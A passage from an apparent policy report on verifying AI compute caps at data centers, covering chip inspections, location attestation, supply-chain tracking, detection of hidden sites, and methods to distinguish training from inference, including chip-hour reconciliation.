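The penalties in an approval only matter if the authority can find out how many chips a site holds and which models they are. Suppose the first hall of the example site is running 35,500 H100s, the second is still empty, and the owner plans to apply to open it in a year. During that year the owner could secretly add chips to the first hall, or install them in another building that the authority doesn't know about.

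### What each check establishes at the declared site

A small swap of chips is a good test of the methods. Suppose the owner replaces 125 H100 servers with 75 B300 servers in the same racks. The 600 new chips draw about 1.4 MW, the same as the 1,000 old ones, but their combined TPP is 36 million instead of 15.8 million. The increase of about 20 million TPP is more than the US licence trigger.

Inspectors who open a server and identify its chips know what it contains that day. If they opened 299 servers at random, they would almost certainly find at least one of the 75. But an inspection can't show what happened between visits, and an owner who knew the date could put the old servers back for the day. Visits therefore have to be random or at very short notice. Ansari describes an auditing framework by Brundage and others whose highest level combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring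 and destructive tests of sample hardware. Brundage and others don't consider that level feasible yet.

Seals help inspectors tell whether servers have been opened between visits. Inspectors put a numbered seal across the lid of each server, and anyone who opens the server has to break it. A broken seal doesn't prove a violation, because technicians also open servers for repairs. The first hall has about 4,400 servers, so if 5 percent of them needed repairs each year, inspectors would find about 220 broken seals a year. The owner should log each repair, and inspectors should open the repaired servers first. In the empty second hall, a broken seal on a power connection is stronger evidence of a violation, because nobody should be switching on equipment there.

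Cameras show when people open a rack or carry out a server. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing the inspectors' cameras at the chips, so that the footage also shows additions and changes to the network. If cameras recorded technicians replacing 125 servers, the operator would struggle to pass the work off as routine repairs, but the footage would rarely show which chips were inside.

Delivery records list the hardware model, and the supplier keeps its own copy, so the owner can't hide a purchase by changing its files. But the owner could still have another company take delivery. Scher and Thiergart therefore also propose joint monitoring of the doors, for which the START treaty is a precedent. Inspectors at the door could open the crates and find the B300s before anyone installed them. This works only if the building has no hidden rooms or entrances. To check for these, Baker and colleagues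 suggest copying the IAEA, whose nuclear inspectors compare a building with its declared design, including during construction. Inspectors could start with the second hall.

A power meter can reveal undeclared chips only while they are running, so it has to record continuously. Otherwise the owner could switch off the extra chips before each reading. Even a continuous meter could miss some chips, because a 1 percent error at the first hall's full load of about 50 MW is 0.5 MW, enough to power about 220 B300s with a combined TPP of 13 million. The swap of 125 servers would cause almost no change in the readings apart from a brief dip while the technicians worked.

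Inspectors have to open servers or check deliveries to identify newer chips in old racks. Seals, cameras and meters mainly help them decide where to look.

### How a location check works

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored in the hardware, and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply. A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

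maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a request and receives the signed answer 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 km away, so it can't be in mainland China. The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because signals in optical fibre are about a third slower than light in a vacuum and the chip needs time to sign. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance of each.

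This precision is useful for export controls but not for a cap on one site. If the owner moved a chip from the first hall to a building 5 km away, the round trip would change by only about 0.03 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays would hide. The check also covers only chips the authority knows about, so it would miss the 600 undeclared B300s in the swap. But the 1,000 H100s that left the hall would stop responding unless someone reconnected them elsewhere, and a list of unresponsive chips would give inspectors a reason to visit. Scher and Thiergart add that the chips must have an internet connection, which the most secret sites may not allow.

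The private key is the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable governments, and that better ones would take at least two more years. Similar hardware has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel module despite its high certification.

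Ansari argues that this security doesn't have to be perfect. A commercial owner would mostly try to alter the software, and signed firmware can make that difficult. A government laboratory could open a chip and probe it, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends hardware on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. To move 1,000 H100s unnoticed, the owner would have to extract 1,000 keys and hope that nobody examined the chips. But if many chips share a design flaw, an owner may not have to attack each one separately.

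### How ready the methods are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as a product or working prototype, "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave each method they covered a feasibility rating and a lead time. Baker and colleagues asked whether a government determined to cheat could get around a method, and they call a method "supplementary" if the government clearly could.

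| Method | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Currently deployable | High feasibility, under 1 year | Supplementary for finding hidden clusters |
| Chip registry | Near-term | High feasibility, under 1 year | Helpful but not essential |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | – | Needs more research to account for computing work |
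| Location checks | Near-term if done in software | High feasibility, 2–4 years | Doubt the security of current chips |
| Satellite images | – | High feasibility, under 1 year | Supplementary |

The ratings are mostly compatible. Inspectors can already visit a known hall, but inspections are a poor way to find undeclared ones. The lead time for location checks, counted from November 2024, ends between late 2026 and late 2028, which fits Ansari's "near-term". But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ansari relies on the same 2024 study of location checks, by Brass and Aarne, as Scher and Thiergart do.

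Harack, Trager and colleagues seem more pessimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that countries could not verify an agreement on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Verifying computations is harder than counting hardware, because it includes checking what the chips are doing. They also make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training over distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so that small data centers need checking too. Their conclusion therefore doesn't rule out an authority starting to count chips now.

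### The US Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some of these checks for chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for exported AI chips. It also reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the act needed, had approved adding it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

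The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed an earlier version in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

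Nvidia has since weakened the industry's objection. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for government audits. This shows that tracking is possible when the customer cooperates, but not that the software would work if a customer tried to falsify the results.

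The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text would also allow "periodic on-site audits or inventories", without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman, a blogger, claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner can prepare for an audit it expects. Rehman also criticises the deadline, which gives the department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement. The department could fix both problems in its own rules. Even a strict version would not help enforce a cap on a site in the United States, because the bill covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries.

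### Following chips from the factory to the data center

A cap on the example site achieves little if the owner installs its next 35,500 chips somewhere else, which it may do openly. The authority still needs to know where those chips went. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow, while the world has tens of thousands of data centers, most of which probably hold no AI chips.

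Tracking starts at the factory, where the maker gives each processor an identity and reports how many it has produced. At the packaging plant, workers join the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Their sales records could serve as a second count, because a factory that hid some of its processors would still have to buy memory for them. The seller and the buyer then both report each transfer, and inspectors match a sample of the chips when they reach a declared site. The final record is a certificate of destruction. At any time, the authority can calculate

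missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit or storage − chips destroyed

Baker and colleagues would check these records on random samples and might exempt buyers of small quantities. They consider this one of the methods that could stand up to a determined government, unlike cameras or satellites alone. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible because so few plants are involved. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for advanced AI chips today.

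The method has two gaps besides the chips that already exist. First, it needs the cooperation of every country that makes AI chips, and China is investing heavily in making its own. Ansari warns that the concentration that makes tracking feasible may not last, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to hold for the next few years. Second, smugglers can divert chips between the factory and the data center. US reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s, with a total TPP of about 51 million.

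### Finding sites that nobody declared

The most complete public search so far, by Epoch AI, used company records, permits and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that it had located facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15 percent. The figure is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, but ownership doesn't establish which building the chips are in.

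Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If the unaccounted-for chips used as much power as H100s, they would fill 14 sites the size of the example site. Most are probably in ordinary use at companies that don't publish their purchases.

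Analysts identify data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection at about 10 MW. A 10 MW data center can fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Data centers below 10 MW are harder to identify because they use cooling equipment that many other buildings also have.

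| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | A large share of commercial buildings |

The 10 MW detection limit comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who trained a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish the smallest size that can be detected, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

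Electricity records can reveal a site that looks normal from above. Data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less when they are empty. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. This check needs the utility's cooperation, and an owner can avoid it by generating its own power, although the turbines may reveal the site. Sensors could pick up vibrations from an underground site's cooling equipment, but investigators would need to know roughly where the site is to place them nearby.

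Whistleblowers can report sites of any size. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs one of the few methods that governments could use almost immediately. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, not including the people who build and maintain the data centers. They propose that staff could privately see some of what their employer had declared and would regularly meet the verifier in person, which makes it harder for a government to silence them. Whistleblowing is less reliable if the owner involves only a few loyal people, and automation may mean that fewer staff know about a project.

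In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act and sent it to the House of Representatives. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. If a $100 million smuggling deal led to a fine of twice its value, the reward could be $20 million to $60 million. The bill would also bar employers from retaliating and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It covers only illegal exports, so a similar law would be needed to give the same rewards and protections to workers who report extra chips at a capped American site.

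### Why detection is likely to fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip into such sites, and finding existing chips outside them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can monitor a known chip whether it belongs to a cluster of 100 or 100,000, and a factory can record each chip it ships. But inspectors can find a hidden site only if it stands out from its surroundings. Smaller sites look more ordinary, so inspectors have more buildings to check.

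Whether satellites can detect a site capable of exceeding a training limit depends heavily on where the limit is set. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A developer would need about 80,000 to reach it in one year, and satellites would probably detect a site that large. But 10,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues in about three days, and 1,000 would reach it in about a month. A site with 1,000 H100s is far too small for satellites to detect reliably.

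Even the higher limit protects only temporarily, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same work. If that amount falls threefold a year, then in just under two years 10,000 H100s could do what takes 80,000 today. If it falls sixtyfold a year, they could do so in about six months.

Sites of any size are harder to find if their owners actively hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. The example site, with 71,000 H100s, is within that range. They acknowledge that their estimates for concealed sites are very uncertain.

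Early tracking of new chips is the best response to this problem. If no new chips could reach hidden sites, governments would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began, and these would gradually fail. Every year of untracked production adds to the number they would have to find. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about small sites, because chip records and whistleblowers can reveal them without anyone recognising the building. But their methods are meant to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, so they might miss a site with a few hundred.

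### Sovereignty, secrecy and cost

Countries that import chips may see these checks as foreign control. The objection is strongest when a location check can also disable a chip, which is known as region locking. The few countries that dominate chip production could then switch off another country's computing. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with its members' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely. Governments could separate location checks from shutdowns, so that a failed check leads to an inspection instead. They could also require several countries to approve any remote shutdown. Separation is the better safeguard for a site cap, because the authority already has seals and can suspend the site's licence.

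Baker and colleagues think an owner's government may trust inspectors from a neutral body more than those from a rival country, but a neutral body would take longer to set up and would have no intelligence service. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Satellites can observe a site without the country's consent, but aircraft need access to its airspace.

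Harack and colleagues treat secrecy as the central political problem for some agreements, since the openness that proves compliance may make a country less secure. Even when inspectors only count chips, a camera or sensor in a data center could contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues propose using simple, identical devices that stay disconnected from the internet, and letting both sides examine them and take some apart at random. Inspectors could watch the recordings on site, and staff would accompany them throughout, as in nuclear inspections. These measures are reasonable for commercial data centers, but a military is likely to resist them.

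Ansari reports that Brass and Aarne estimated a location network with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. That estimate assumes the chips can protect their keys. If they can't, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart describe a cheaper alternative, which is to enclose each existing chip or server in a tamper-proof box with a secure processor. This might take one to two years to develop and another to produce and install.

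Inspections cost more in total as the power threshold for inspecting a site falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the high estimates, two week-long visits a year to every site would take about 50 teams for the sites above 10 MW and about 1,200 for all those above 0.1 MW. Most of the smaller sites may have no AI chips, but someone would have to confirm that. Scher and Thiergart propose moving AI chips into fewer buildings without changing who owns them. That would make inspections cheaper, but a small country might then have to keep its chips abroad.

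## Checking how the capacity is used

Counting chips is enough to enforce a cap in TPP and memory bandwidth, but other conditions depend on how the owner uses the chips. An approval might limit the total FLOP that go into any one model, or allow only inference in the second hall of the example site. Inspectors who opened every server there would find the same 35,500 H100s whether the owner was training or running models. A training run on those chips at 40 percent utilisation would exceed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about eight days, so an annual inspection would come far too late.

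Researchers have proposed seven main methods for checking or limiting use.

| Method | Input | Calculation | Output | Working system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Chips allocated and hours billed | Chip-hours × rated speed | Upper bound on each customer's FLOP | Yes, for billing |
| Workload classification | Power, network and memory signals | Comparison with recordings of known work | A label such as "training", with an error rate | Prototypes |
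| Rerunning | Code, data and saved copies of a model | Repeat of random segments on trusted machines | Match or mismatch with the declaration | Research protocols |
| On-chip counters | Operations a chip performs | Running total | FLOP per chip | Only for debugging |
| Guarantee processors | Data entering and leaving a chip | Test against agreed rules | Signed report, or a block on the work | Designs |
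| Expiring licences | Signed permission with an allowance | Allowance minus work done | Chip runs, slows down or stops | Designs |
| Fixed groups | List of chips that may work together | Check of each link against the list | Fast links inside the group, slow ones outside | No such chips |

### Provider records

Cloud providers' chip-hour records give an upper bound on the total FLOP each customer used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that would combine billing records with allocation logs and usage metrics.

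Ansari rates this method as usable today. It works best when the provider and the customer are separate companies, and providers would probably have to share data about customers who rent from several of them. A developer that owns its data center writes its own records, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that it could report 80 percent of its compute as inference while using the whole site to train one model. To check this kind of developer, the authority needs evidence from the machines.

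### Telling training from inference

A classifier is a program that learns from recordings of known work and then labels new recordings. In a study that Ansari cites, classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power, network traffic and memory bandwidth. The operators in that study were cooperating, but more recent experiments also tested operators that tried to disguise their training.

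*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as temperature and power, taken once a second. The classifier reached 98.2 percent accuracy. The abstract gives this figure for all 1,404 runs, which covered nine GPU models, but the results section presents it as a baseline that excludes disguised work. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. The method also relies on the operator being unable to alter the readings, which would require protections that today's chips lack.

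An outside sensor avoids that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stands out mainly because the chip updates the model's parameters in each step. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip draws power differently than during the rest of the step. They then tried four kinds of disguise, each time training the classifier on three kinds and testing it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 percent of cases in three of these tests and 48 to 88 percent in the other. An extra rule raised that last figure to at least 98 percent.

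These error rates, though small for one chip, would produce many errors across a whole site. Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate was 3.06 percent, so one reading from each of the example site's 8,900 servers would produce about 270 false alarms even if none of them was training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a different approach, in which a monitor learns the declared work and reports anything that doesn't fit. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of one kind of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 71,000 chips would produce about 8,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor also needs a complete and honest recording of the declared work, which inspectors would have to supervise.

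It would be more practical to start with the power meter on each hall. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results roughly once a second, so the hall's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that inference lacks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a sonar method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

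A false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about three false alarms a day in each hall. Watching for a whole day before deciding cuts the rate to 0.1 percent per run, and the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise in the study. In small-scale tests, a developer using that disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

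The study by Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data, and nobody has yet published a test of the method at a real data center. The method detects the rhythm that training produces in power use, so other equipment with a similar cycle can set it off. But the authority needs to meter the halls anyway, and a faster meter would add little to the cost. If the meter picked up the training rhythm in an inference-only hall, inspectors could then put probes on a sample of servers.

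### Rerunning declared work

A meter can show that a hall is being used for training, but it can't measure how many FLOP went into a particular model. The developer has to declare that figure, and inspectors can check it by rerunning part of the training.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in each interval. Inspectors choose an interval at random and load the copy saved at its start onto a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides have examined and physically secured. They run the declared code and data and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the two match, inspectors can count the operations in that interval and estimate the total for the run.

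Suppose the example site spends 100 days training one model and saves 10,000 copies of it, about 14 minutes apart. By the sampling formula for the first inspection, checking 299 random segments of training between copies gives a 95 percent chance of finding a problem that affects 1 percent of all segments. Rerunning those 299 segments within another 100 days would occupy about 2,100 H100s. With 100,000 shorter segments, 210 H100s would be enough, but the developer would have to store ten times as many copies.

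Ansari rates rerunning calculations as a method that needs research. Chips don't always give identical results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error. Baker and colleagues also list tests for deliberately misleading code and data among the unsolved problems. Three of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include rerunning.

Rerunning can confirm only the work that the owner declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would hash and timestamp all traffic into and out of a data center. The owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the traffic. The design is still schematic.

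### Reconciling the example site's chip-hours

The authority can look for undeclared work by comparing the time the chips had with the time the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues give this formula for one version of the check:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Inspectors assume the highest utilisation that is realistic for the work. A lower figure would overestimate the chip-hours the work needed, and the owner could use the excess for other work.

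Over 100 days, the site's 71,000 H100s provide 170.4 million chip-hours. This figure should be calculated from the verified chip list, not the site's power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kW, 18 percent below their rating. At that draw, 100 MW could run up to 95,000 H100s, so an estimate based on 1.4 kW per chip could miss as many as 57 million chip-hours.

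Suppose the approval limits each model to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training. The owner declares that it used a fifth of its chip-hours to train one model and three-fifths for inference, and that the chips were idle for the rest.

| Declared use | Chip-hours declared | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 34.1 million | 27.3 million | 6.8 million |
| Inference | 102.2 million | 97.1 million | 5.1 million |
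| Idle | 34.1 million | 33.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Total | 170.4 million | 157.5 million | 12.9 million |

The training row has a gap because the owner achieved 40 percent utilisation and the inspectors assume 50 percent, a level that Baker and colleagues say developers already commonly reach. For inference, the table assumes that rerunning a sample of requests accounts for 95 percent of the inference time. Idle time is easier to confirm. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), power falls to about 20 to 25 percent of its full level when chips are idle, so meters on the servers can count most idle hours. The table assumes that the meters miss 1 million of these hours.

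The unexplained time is acceptable only if it is too short to take any model over the limit. The worst case is that the owner used all of it to continue training the declared model:

largest tolerable remainder = (limit − FLOP already declared for the model) ÷ highest FLOP per chip-hour

At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.56 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. The largest tolerable remainder is therefore 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3.56 × 10<sup>18</sup>, or 14.6 million chip-hours, which is 8.6 percent of the total. The site passes because its remainder is 1.7 million chip-hours below this limit.

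Much of the remainder may be due to ordinary inefficiency. If a rerun showed that this training job couldn't exceed 42 percent utilisation, the gap in the training row would shrink to 1.6 million chip-hours and the total to 7.7 million. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, so that they don't fail the check through inefficiency alone.

Lower limits leave much less room for error. The next table shows the largest tolerable remainder if the owner declares no training at all.

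| Limit on training one model | Largest tolerable remainder | Share of the site's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 28.1 million chip-hours | 16.5 percent |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.8 million | 1.6 percent |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 0.28 million | 0.16 percent |

The last row shows the ban that Scher and colleagues proposed. Baker and colleagues note that chip utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, so inspectors are unlikely to account for a large site's inference to within 0.16 percent. At a site this big, reconciliation could support a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but an inference-only condition would have to rely mainly on classification.

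Remainders also add up, because a limit on total FLOP has no end date. If the site left another 12.9 million chip-hours unexplained in the next 100 days, the combined 25.8 million would be well over the tolerable amount. The authority should carry each remainder forward until the owner explains it.

The approval also has to define which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that the operator declares as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Counting only unique operations better measures the work that went into the model, but the owner would then have to account for the repeated ones separately.

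In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated this kind of accounting as moderately feasible within a year. That seems optimistic for a strict check, because Baker and colleagues still list the sensors, the trusted clusters and better estimates of utilisation as work to be done.

### Chips that record or limit their own work

Chips that securely counted their own operations would make many of these estimates unnecessary. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory access and network traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging software. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest but least secure option.

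Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and others that new on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to deploy widely. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, such chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even at the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 420-fold between the end of 2026 and mid-2032. The example site's H100s would never have the new counters, so an authority can't wait for those counters before setting its first conditions.

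The operation counts from individual chips also have to be combined into a total for each model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a shared log in which chips would add up their operations and record hashes of outside data, so that a verifier could tell when one job built on another. The log would be small, roughly 30 MB for a million data sources.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate guarantee processor, sealed with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data and instructions would pass through this processor. It could issue a signed statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or the model. With different firmware, it could also refuse to continue a run that reached the limit. If anyone tried to open the enclosure,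 the device would erase the keys it uses to sign statements.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Ansari adds that nobody has published a measurement of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

Expiring licences are a simpler control. A chip would receive a signed allowance of operations, deduct the ones it performed, and slow down or stop when none were left. For example, a monthly allowance of 10<sup>21</sup> operations would let an H100 run at about 39 percent of its 16-bit speed for 30 days. One design that Ansari describes uses 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, together taking up less than 1 percent of its area. Another design would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks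 chip features in a similar way, so the idea works commercially, but no one has proven that it would be secure against a determined government.

A simple allowance, like a cap on chips, limits all work equally. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) want to use licences and FLOP caps to stop dangerous training worldwide, but they acknowledge that mechanisms requiring new hardware aren't ready. For a single site, licences would be most useful as a backup to the physical power-off. The authority would need a reliable way to renew them, because a missed renewal could shut down a site that had met every condition.

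### Bandwidth limits and distributed training

A bandwidth limit is meant to prevent large training runs without anyone having to examine the work. Chips in an approved group could exchange data at full speed, but their links to chips outside the group would be slow. Ansari describes a proposal to limit these outside links to 1 GB/s, while the adapters at the example site carry 50 GB/s per chip.

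The effect of a bandwidth limit depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole group. Training the trillion-parameter model used earlier to test a link between sites requires exchanging about 2,000 GB of updates after every step. If a group of 256 chips had 1 GB/s in total, one exchange would take 33 minutes. If each chip had its own 1 GB/s, the chips could share the work and finish in about eight seconds. A rule meant to stop large training runs would therefore have to limit the group's total bandwidth.

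Distributed training weakens even a strict limit, because it lets each group train for many steps before combining results with the others. If the groups exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step, they need one five-hundredth of the bandwidth. The model may learn less efficiently, because its copies drift apart between exchanges. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are about a hundredth the size of the one in the example, so they don't prove that the methods work at the frontier, but progress has been rapid.

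Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training while still allowing other large-scale computing. No existing chips have such a limit built in, although an authority could restrict a site's external links with ordinary network equipment. Barnett suggests other responses to distributed training, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic. He thinks a capable adversary might get around the traffic checks. A bandwidth limit is best treated as a way to slow training, and the authority should add linked sites together when it reconciles chip-hours.

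### Why inference is harder to limit

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with 1 TB of weights would fit on 16 H100s, which is two of the example site's 8,900 servers. Over 100 days, those two servers would use 38,400 chip-hours, about 0.02 percent of the site's total and far too little to show up in a reconciliation.

Classification can only identify the work as inference, not what the model is being used for. Power readings could look alike whether the same model is answering customers' questions or helping to design a weapon. Barnett describes two possible checks for cases where a dangerous model already exists. Inspectors could look for prohibited uses, or they could verify that chips run only approved models. The second is less intrusive for users, but it would have to cover even small clusters.

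Training customers are also few and easy to identify, whereas an inference service may handle huge numbers of short requests, many of them from other programs. Monitoring each request would affect users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing inference already have some commercial technology behind them. But they work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

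Large amounts of inference are easier to control. Barnett points out that if a dangerous ability requires a model to reason for a long time or to run as thousands of copies, it may need a cluster big enough for inspectors to monitor. A cap on installed capacity limits how many copies a site can run at once, and the authority can enforce the cap without reading anyone's requests.
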